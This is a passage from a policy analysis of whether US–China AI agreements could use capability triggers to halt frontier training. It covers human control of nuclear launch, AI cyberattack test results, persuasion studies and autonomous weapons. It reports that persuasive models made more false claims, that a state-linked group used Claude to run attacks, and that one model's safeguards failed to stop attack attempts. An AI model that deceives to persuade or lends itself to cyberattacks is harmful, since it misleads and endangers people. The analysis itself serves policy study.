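Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a person "in the loop". GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said Washington would welcome similar statements from China and Russia. The framework that accompanied Biden's national security memorandum that October made the promise an order, forbidding agencies to use AI to remove a person from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) notes that agencies can seek waivers for some risky uses of AI but not for this one.

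The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Congress passed that December, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty.

China was slower to commit. In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul, attended by nearly 100 countries, adopted a non-binding text calling for human control and involvement in actions concerning nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks before the Lima meeting. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its mind, he said only that the two countries had not had this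 agreement a year earlier and now did.

| Text | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Actions that inform or carry out a decision on nuclear use | Non-binding, and China did not sign |
| US framework, October 2024 | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use | Order to agencies |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
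| US defence act, December 2024 | Actions that carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in law |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Major military operations | One side's spoken account |

The Lima statement is narrower than the Seoul text because it leaves out the actions that inform a decision. That may be why China could accept it two months later, though neither government has said so.

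### The Shenzhen understanding

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 is broader and vaguer, and the public knows of it mainly from Bessent's interview. AsiaOne quoted him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

Those two phrases cover different things. Choosing a target for a single drone is a military decision but hardly a major action, so whether the understanding covers autonomous weapons below the nuclear level may depend on which phrase applies. A person can also be "involved" without being in control, as when an officer presses a button after a machine has chosen the target, the weapon and the moment.

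Bessent did not single out nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne quoted, and Xinhua's readout has only Xi's general remark that AI should stay under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither government appears to have published a text defining the understanding's terms. Until one does, the Lima statement remains the clearer commitment, and the Shenzhen understanding is mainly evidence that Trump's officials are comfortable with the same idea.

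### Why both countries fear a mistaken launch

If a machine in either country launched nuclear missiles by mistake, the other country would probably fire back, and both could be destroyed within hours. Neither government gains from being the only one exposed to that risk, which is also why the United States could share its designs for permissive action links with Moscow.

False alarms have happened often enough to make the fear reasonable. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* examines what might have happened in several Cold War cases if the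 two sides had trusted AI with the decision to launch.

Petrov's reasoning depended on knowledge about war that the satellite system did not have. An AI system might have that knowledge too, and a current model would very likely flag five missiles as unusually few for a surprise attack. But nobody has fired nuclear missiles at a nuclear power, so developers would have to train and test such a system on imagined attacks.

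### The appeal of certain retaliation

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Leaders who wait for certainty may die before they can respond. A machine could process the warning data in seconds, and it could retaliate even if the people authorized to order it were dead. A government that fears a surprise attack might therefore see giving a machine control of launch as a way to prevent one.

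The Soviet Union went some way towards this with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Published accounts depend heavily on former Soviet officers and differ on details, but most agree on the outline. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, radiation and shaking ground. If they found these signs and the links to the General Staff had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. The officers could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

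The designers had also considered a fully automatic version with no officers, which the leadership is said to have rejected. Perimeter therefore probably just met the rule that Biden and Xi later agreed on. The officers would have made the final choice, but the system would have determined when they gained the authority to make it, and they would have had little information besides its readings.

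Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who knows that his country will retaliate after his death has less reason to hurry when a warning is uncertain. This is a serious argument, and it means that some automation could make both sides safer, but it doesn't require letting the machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet government also weakened its case by keeping the system secret, since the system could not deter an enemy who didn't know about it.

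A hypothetical example illustrates when full delegation would appeal to a government. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years, and officers would launch by mistake in 1 out of 1,000 such alarms, while a machine would do so in 1 out of 100. Delegation then adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of an accidental nuclear war each decade. If accidental and deliberate nuclear wars are equally bad, delegation is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.9 points. A government that puts that chance at 0.5 per cent a decade could not gain even if delegation deterred every attack. A government that puts it at 5 per cent, and thinks a guaranteed response would cut it by a fifth, would gain slightly, because the chance of attack would fall by 1 point.

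The shared fear therefore depends on how safe each government thinks its retaliation is. Chinese leaders have more reason to worry than American leaders, who have submarines that an enemy would struggle to find. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Golden Dome, the missile defence that Trump announced in 2025, threatens to fuel a new arms race. If such a defence could stop the few Chinese missiles left after an American first strike, Beijing would see more value in a guaranteed and immediate response. China is also expanding and modernising its arsenal, which is another way to make retaliation certain and so may reduce the temptation to automate launch.

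The idea has had American supporters too. In 2019, the defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand" because new weapons were leaving the president too little time to decide. Neither the United States nor China has publicly adopted such a plan. For now, both seem to expect more harm than gain from letting a machine decide to launch, so full delegation probably passes the mutual-fear test. Support for the rule could weaken if either country began to doubt that its forces would survive a first strike.

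Russia is not party to the Lima statement, and Russian officers have said that Perimeter still exists. On the day of the Shenzhen understanding, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met for over an hour and discussed nuclear arms, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). They also announced agreements on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Russia's participation would matter far more to a rule on launch decisions than to an agreement on frontier training.

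### Trying to write the trigger

Negotiators who wanted to turn the Lima rule into a halt trigger might write that both countries will stop frontier training if either lets a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

A sensor, a timer and a few lines of code could break the rule without a frontier model. Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic system in the 1980s, before anything like today's AI existed. If China installed such a system, the resulting halt would stop American and Chinese laboratories from training models that had nothing to do with it.

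A training halt would also leave the AI system connected to nuclear launch. The responsible government could end the delegation in a day by disconnecting the system and returning the decision to people, without changing anything at a data centre. Rivals might still threaten a training halt as a punishment, much as they might threaten tariffs. But the two countries would then have chosen the halt for the harm it does, and it would also harm the country that had kept the rule.

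Inspectors would first have to discover the delegation. An inspection of frontier training looks at chips, electricity and perhaps training data. Evidence of delegation would be in the wiring, software and standing orders of a command bunker, which are among a state's best-kept secrets. Perimeter needed bunkers, sensors and special rockets, and outsiders still learned of it only after the Cold War. Neither government is likely to open its command system to inspectors, because a rival that knew how launch orders travel would know how to block them. This is an extreme form of the problem Coe and Vaynman identify with inspection. Even full access might not reveal the delegation, since a government could keep an officer at the desk and tell him to approve whatever the machine recommends.

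The negotiators could instead tie the halt to a model's capability, but they would need to test how well it makes launch decisions, perhaps by measuring how often it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. A test of whether a model can make the decision at all would be too easy to pass, because almost any program can answer yes or no when asked whether to launch.

That test would halt training just as greater skill made models less likely to cause the accident that both countries fear. In the biological trial, the danger rises with the score, because a higher-scoring model gives terrorists more help. But in nuclear warning, a model that misreads 1 false alarm in 10,000 is safer than one that misreads 1 in 100, though relying on either would be foolish. The nuclear danger depends mostly on how much authority people give the system, which no laboratory test of a model can measure.

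A model far stronger than today's would also comply with the rule, as long as nobody gave it the decision. The Biden administration wanted both powerful AI and human control of that decision. When Sullivan introduced the memorandum of October 2024, he said that the United States had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals. According to Liang, Sullivan argued that making AI secure and trustworthy would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down". In his view, then, rules on use help a country adopt AI quickly. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, with one American and one Chinese author, also treats human control as a matter of acceptable uses.

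### Better models and the temptation to delegate

A supporter of a halt could reply that frontier training still matters because leaders will be more willing to trust a machine that has outperformed their officers for years. Soviet leaders had good reason to distrust the computers of the 1980s, but a president whose AI system had handled 10,000 simulated alarms without a mistake might be tempted to trust it. Stopping training before such a system existed would prevent that.

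A record of 10,000 successes in simulation would deserve less trust than it seems to. Even if the simulations were perfect, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A real attack might also look unlike any simulation. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and pushed the armed forces to adopt the technology, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that launch decisions "should remain the sole domain of human leaders". His view suggests that enthusiasm for military AI need not extend to nuclear launch.

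AI could also indirectly increase the temptation to delegate launch decisions to machines. If it helped one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles, the threatened side would have less confidence in its ability to retaliate, and might delegate to a crude machine out of fear. This seems more worrying than overconfidence in a clever model. But either military would want to be the only one able to find hidden launchers, so this capability fails the mutual-fear test. It is therefore a reason to worry about stronger AI, but it does not provide a test result at which both governments would agree to stop training.

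### Advice that nobody questions

A person can make every launch decision without contributing anything to it. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), written three weeks after the Lima meeting, discusses the risks that AI brings to nuclear command even when a person stays in the loop. An article in China-US Focus warns that a fast-moving battlefield that uses AI could outpace human commanders or "seduce" them, and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

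Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, an officer who believes every alarm because the system detects 99 per cent of attacks will be wrong about 99 times out of 100. Petrov avoided that mistake, partly because he knew that his system was new and did not fully trust it. His successors may trust theirs more, because they may have used it for years and it may explain its conclusions in persuasive prose.

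The reported near-miss over the Chinese cargo ship followed this pattern, but the analyst who caught the mistake had time to reread the chatbot's report. Officers facing a missile warning might not have that time.

This is the most convincing objection to relying on the Lima rule alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) calls people the most essential element of nuclear command and control. But people can fill that role only if they have information that did not come from the machine. The American framework at least touches on this problem, because its ban covers actions that inform a decision, while the Lima statement does not mention the problem.

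The objection still does not justify a training trigger, because AI systems less advanced than frontier models can also pose the danger, and militaries can address it more directly. They can require a second warning from an independent source and make officers practise overruling the system.

### Practice for a harder agreement

The last reply is that a modest rule can prepare two governments for a more demanding one. Sullivan called the Lima statement the start of a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS before the May summit, proposed that experts meet to work out what human control means in concrete terms. It argued that military AI is the most tractable AI issue between the two countries because both want to avoid unintended escalation. It conceded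 to critics who doubt that China would keep a bargain that Beijing's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal is a reason for vigilance.

Progress after Lima was slow. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by early May 2026, according to CNAS. Officials can now continue talks through the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026. The Lima statement was one sentence and required neither side to give up anything it was using, yet it took a year of what Stokes and Remler call "grinding diplomacy", and Brookings traces its groundwork to five years of unofficial talks that Brookings helped to run.

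Habits learned in talks on nuclear command may not transfer well to a training halt, either. The talks would teach officers to agree on definitions and describe their procedures, while a conditional halt would require officials to compare model tests, admit inspectors to data centres and order companies to stop work. Stokes and Remler recommend talks on military AI partly because the results need not put "unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation". Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding by saying that it had nothing to do with competition, which could not be said of a halt.

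For more relevant practice, the two militaries could agree on a set of invented warning scenarios, test how often their officers accept a wrong recommendation from an AI system, and exchange the results. Neither side would have to reveal its codes or real procedures. Each would learn whether its rival's officers can still overrule a machine, and both governments would gain some experience of trusting the other's measurements.

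## Offensive cyber, persuasion and battlefield autonomy: capabilities states want

The United States and China both want AI that can break into computer networks, AI that can change people's opinions, and weapons that can choose their own targets. That counts against using these capabilities as triggers for halting training. Skill at breaking into networks would still suit a trigger in two respects. It rises as developers train stronger models, and it is much easier to test than how much authority a government gives a model over nuclear weapons, which no test of the model can measure.

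### The cyber tests of 2026

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not release the model to the public. It launched Project Glasswing to give access to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

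By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, were slower. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

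The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In its tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one range, The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported on December 2, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra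 solved it in all 11 completed runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The still older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results, and an intelligence agency would have both.

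Negotiators could use an existing threshold for this danger. Under one part of OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. No developer and government institute have similarly agreed on a measured result for the biological trigger. If the two countries had made "Critical" cyber skill a halt trigger, they would now be arguing about when to stop training.

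### What each government would give up

The United States and China already use hacking for espionage and to prepare for war. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so they could cause disruption in a crisis. China denies this, and in October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into its national time service. After American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas during the raid.

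AI has started to do some of this work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. If only one state had a model as capable as Astra, it could presumably watch far more targets with the same number of skilled people.

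In a September 2026 article, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not allege that anyone had used them against China. His ministry also runs much of China's own foreign espionage, so his alarm at American models is poor evidence that he would want China to go without equivalents.

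A cyber capability can also harm the state that built it. In 2017, an unknown group published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency. Within weeks, hackers whom Washington later linked to North Korea used one of them in WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals, American companies and Chinese universities. The attack clearly showed that the United States and China shared this danger, but neither government stopped building such tools.

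Defenders also have to find flaws before they can repair them, so a halt would set them back too. Project Glasswing gave a group of mostly American companies several months' use of a model that their Chinese competitors could not get. Chinese users of the same software benefit when its makers repair it, but Chinese companies could not use the model to search their own code. Being the only country with such a model is therefore useful for defence as well as attack.

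Attackers may have the advantage for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument of Dave Chismon, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This advantage increases the danger, but also makes the capability more valuable to a government that plans to attack. Offensive cyber fails the mutual-fear test, and better evidence of what models can do is unlikely to change that.

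### Could access by criminals be the trigger?

A government gains little when a criminal gang learns to shut down hospitals. The two countries could therefore leave their own hackers out of the agreement and use the cyberattack ability available to non-state actors as the trigger. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 thought such groups would gain some state-level skills within a year.

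Evidence of the danger has grown since then. In September, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attacks were becoming faster and cheaper, largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. So far, the harm looks more like a costly rise in crime than a catastrophe that would justify halting an industry.

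The sole-possession gain is close to zero, but perhaps not zero, because some governments hire criminals or private companies to hack for them, and others tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners. i-Soon, a Chinese company whose files were leaked in 2024, sold hacking services to police and intelligence agencies. A government that relies on such companies may not want a strict definition of "non-state". Even so, this version of the trigger comes much closer to passing than offensive cyber in general.

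The greater difficulty is that criminals and states can use the same model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees attacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without help. A company that makes a model better at programming will therefore probably make it better at hacking too, even unintentionally. As with biological skills, whether criminals can use this ability depends on how the company releases and protects the model. A government could keep the model secret, give it to its own spies, and truthfully say that no criminal had access. It could also deliberately trigger the halt by letting one of its companies publish a dangerous model.

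A supporter of the trigger could answer that such secrets do not last. In a joint American and British government evaluation, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The Decoder reported that AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leaders on cyber tasks, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's skill by about the middle of 2027. AISI warned that its estimate does not show whether open models will repeat the leaders' more recent jumps, so this could take longer.

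On this view, stopping frontier training is the only sure way to keep the skill from criminals, because whatever the leading companies train today will be available to everyone within a year. This is the best argument for the trigger, but it assumes companies will keep publishing their strongest models. The two governments could forbid that instead, which would be much less disruptive than halting training.

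### Moonshot's partial restraint

One Chinese company has tried to make an open-weight model less useful to hackers without stopping its training. When Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

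*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot scored a rival open model from DeepSeek at 85.7 per cent, so attackers could regain some of the lost capability by using that model instead.

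Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's description of the cuts frank and unusual for a product launch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* claims consistent gains in every field after a large increase in the final stage of training. If general training raises hacking skill this much even after a developer removes the obvious material, an agreement that forbade only cyber training would leave most of the danger in place. However, Moonshot may have made shallow cuts to protect the model's programming ability, and deeper cuts might have limited its hacking skill more.

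The company also trained the uncut version, at least for comparison. Withholding it limits what the public can download, but would not prevent Chinese intelligence services from asking for the version that is better at hacking. This is probably why such a measure is easier for a government to accept than a halt to training. Washington and Beijing could agree on a maximum cyber score for open-weight models, which would restrict their companies but not their own agencies.

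### Persuasion

Talking to an AI model can change people's political opinions, though the measured effects are modest. The largest experiments so far, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, were published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and measured how far participants' opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27 per cent. Making the model larger, or letting it tailor its arguments to each person, made less difference. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and a larger share of their claims were false than those of less persuasive models.

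In a *Nature* paper published the same month, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether models could persuade voters in real elections. About two months before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies measured for campaign videos. In Canada and Poland, models moved voters about 10 points towards candidates they opposed.

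The participants were volunteers who had agreed to talk with a model. Most voters would not sit through the conversation, and a real campaign would face opponents with their own models. But the experiments used models that are now old, so current ones may well be more persuasive. A government would notice a tool that could shift even a small part of a foreign electorate by several points, especially if it could run millions of conversations cheaply.

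Both governments have already tried to influence opinion abroad. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use false identities on Chinese social media to spread criticism of Xi's government, and that the American military had secretly tried to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines during the pandemic. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised documents about GoLaxy, a company with links to the Chinese state. The documents describe false identities run by AI, as well as profiles of more than 100 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the account.

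The Chinese government seems to expect much more harm at home. The first of six major AI risks listed in Chen's article was a direct threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Cowhig (2026), a translator's account of the ministry's warnings, explains the fear that networks of AI accounts could cheaply mass-produce varied, human-sounding arguments and so endanger the Communist Party's rule. China might conceivably give up this tool abroad in return for protection from it at home.

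The Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting that bargain. In 2025 it disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, which it accused of censoring Americans. Some members of Congress in both parties worry much more than the administration does about Chinese propaganda, but even they would struggle to agree with Beijing on a definition of harmful persuasion.

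If an American chatbot accurately described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square to a student in Shanghai, Chinese officials would consider the answer harmful political content, while Americans would consider it correct. American evaluators compare models using what NIST calls a "CCP alignment score", and they count agreement with the Chinese Communist Party as a fault. Each government would want the trigger to apply to its rival's model but not to its own.

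A training halt would also do little to reduce the danger from AI persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small open-weight model they had trained for persuasion performed about as well as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. A propaganda office could train models it already has in the same way. Persuasion therefore fails the mutual-fear test, at least for the United States, and would be a weak reason to stop frontier training even if it passed.

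### Battlefield autonomy

Autonomous weapons can keep operating when an enemy jams their radio links, react faster than human operators, and let one soldier direct many machines. All three abilities would matter in a war over Taiwan, which the American and Chinese militaries both prepare for. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay a Chinese invasion.

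In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, explicitly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline, and a new group for autonomous warfare took over the work. In 2025 the US Air Force began test flights of two uncrewed jets that will fight beside crewed ones. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, robot vehicles and very large underwater drones at its military parade that September. Earlier that year, the state-owned arms company Norinco presented an autonomous combat-support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI.

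The two governments have shown little interest in common rules for such weapons. On February 4 and 5, 2026, 85 states attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), 40 had endorsed its closing document by late February. Neither the United States nor China was among them, even though the document was not legally binding. Both had endorsed the first summit's text in 2023, but in 2024 the United States endorsed the second and China did not.

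Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. The American refusal may therefore have had as much to do with diplomacy as with weapons. The Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapons should always stay under human control. He also said China would "advance military intelligentization", meaning the use of AI throughout its armed forces, and promised that it would not engage in an arms race.

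Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper *Beijing Daily*, explained the refusals more bluntly, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin said Washington feared that rules would slow it down and erode its lead, while China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop its own systems. A Chinese state newspaper is a biased source on American motives, but it had no obvious reason to invent China's. Jin also thought both countries worried that rivals would secretly break the rules, and called the result a prisoner's dilemma.

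Most of the direct harm from autonomous weapons would fall on the enemy. They can also harm the side that uses them, by shooting down its own aircraft or turning a minor clash into a war, and the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions suggests that both see some of this danger. But a government can reduce these risks with testing and rules of engagement. Since 2018, China's diplomats have supported a ban on the use of autonomous weapons, but only those that meet several criteria, including that they attack indiscriminately and that nobody can switch them off. Very few armies would want such a weapon. For the weapons that armies do want, the expected gain from being the only side to have them looks larger than the harm.

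#### Which weapons depend on frontier training

Most autonomous weapons would hardly notice a halt.

| System | What it runs on | Effect of a halt on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles | Radar and fixed rules, in service since 1980 | None |
| Drones that circle until they detect an enemy radar | A sensor and a simple program, in use since the 1990s | None |
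| Drones that recognise a vehicle and follow it | A small image-recognition model on board | Almost none |
| Large groups of drones that divide up a task | Many small programs, perhaps with a larger model to coordinate them | Slower progress |
| Planning of campaigns and selection of targets | Large general-purpose models in data centres | Much slower progress |

A small drone cannot carry the computers that run a frontier model, and its radio link to a data centre may fail when it is needed. Its developers instead train a small model on pictures of tanks or ships, using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model. Frontier models can help engineers write the software for such drones, so a halt would have some indirect effect, but existing models can do much of that work.

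Planning is different because it draws on general knowledge and reasoning. An officer might ask a model to read thousands of reports, propose targets and revise an attack plan after the enemy moves. More capable frontier models would probably do this better. Because a person would normally still approve the result, the system might not count as an autonomous weapon.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows how much the American military wants freedom to use AI models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it said frontier models were not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and declared the company a supply chain risk. Better training is one way to make models more reliable, so a military that accepted Anthropic's objection to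 autonomous weapons would have a reason to want training to continue.

### When states have given up useful weapons

A serious objection to all three verdicts is that states have sometimes held back weapons they considered useful because they feared what the other side would do in return. Germany and the Allies both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's armies in battle, although Germany had invented nerve agents that the Allies knew little about. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against nuclear missiles, although each would have liked a shield. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Fear of retaliation might also lead the United States and China to hold back AI capabilities they want.

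States abandoned other restraints when the weapon became useful enough. In the 1930s the naval powers promised not to sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Germany dropped the rule early in the war, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

Poison gas also differs from a halt on training because both sides kept their gas, and the other side's ability to reply in kind made each cautious. Fear of retaliation therefore supports rules against using a weapon, such as a promise not to attack hospitals or nuclear command systems, but it gives each government a reason to keep training models it could use to retaliate.

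The mutual-fear test is even harder to meet, because a rival without the capability would have to threaten some other retaliation, such as missiles or a trade embargo. Suppose, again with invented figures, that using an AI cyberweapon is worth 30 to a government, that having it causes a harm of 8, and that retaliation would cause a harm of 100. The government would give up the weapon only if it thought retaliation was more than 22 per cent likely. If it used the same model only for spying, the gain might fall to 10 and the chance of retaliation to 1 per cent. The government would still be 1 better off, so it would keep the model for spying.

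The missile treaties are a better precedent, since they limited what the two sides could possess. Each government expected a continued race to leave it worse off, and each could check compliance, using satellites for missile defences and both satellites and inspectors for ground-launched missiles. For AI, each government would have to believe that a certain level of cyber or military capability could disarm the other's nuclear forces, and that its rival would attack to stop it from reaching that level. Being the only country with the capability would then be dangerous in itself. Each would also have to detect the other's progress early and attribute it correctly, and the two would have to be close enough that neither expected to finish first.

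Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a form of deterrence already exists for the most ambitious AI projects, because a state that sees its rival approaching dominance in AI can sabotage the work. If governments came to believe such threats, they might prefer halting training over a campaign of sabotage. But much of that sabotage requires strong offensive cyber capabilities, so the theory gives states another reason to develop them.

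An agreement Barack Obama and Xi reached in September 2015 is closer to what the two countries have managed in practice. Under threat of American sanctions, China joined the United States in promising not to hack companies to pass their secrets to its own firms. Security researchers recorded fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, and both countries kept their hackers. Washington gave up only something it said it did not do.

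## What a shared trigger costs the leading and the trailing power

A halt on frontier training would burden both governments far more than the 2015 promise on hacking did, and would burden them unequally. Even under identical terms, one country would stop with better models and more chips than the other, and the two would probably reach the trigger months apart. How much these differences matter depends on the size of the American lead, and estimates of it differ by a factor of two or more.

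### How far behind is China?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open-weight model trails closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4, and by this measure it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

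The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months in early 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its score at 160, between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

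The measured gap between models can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the subject tested. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

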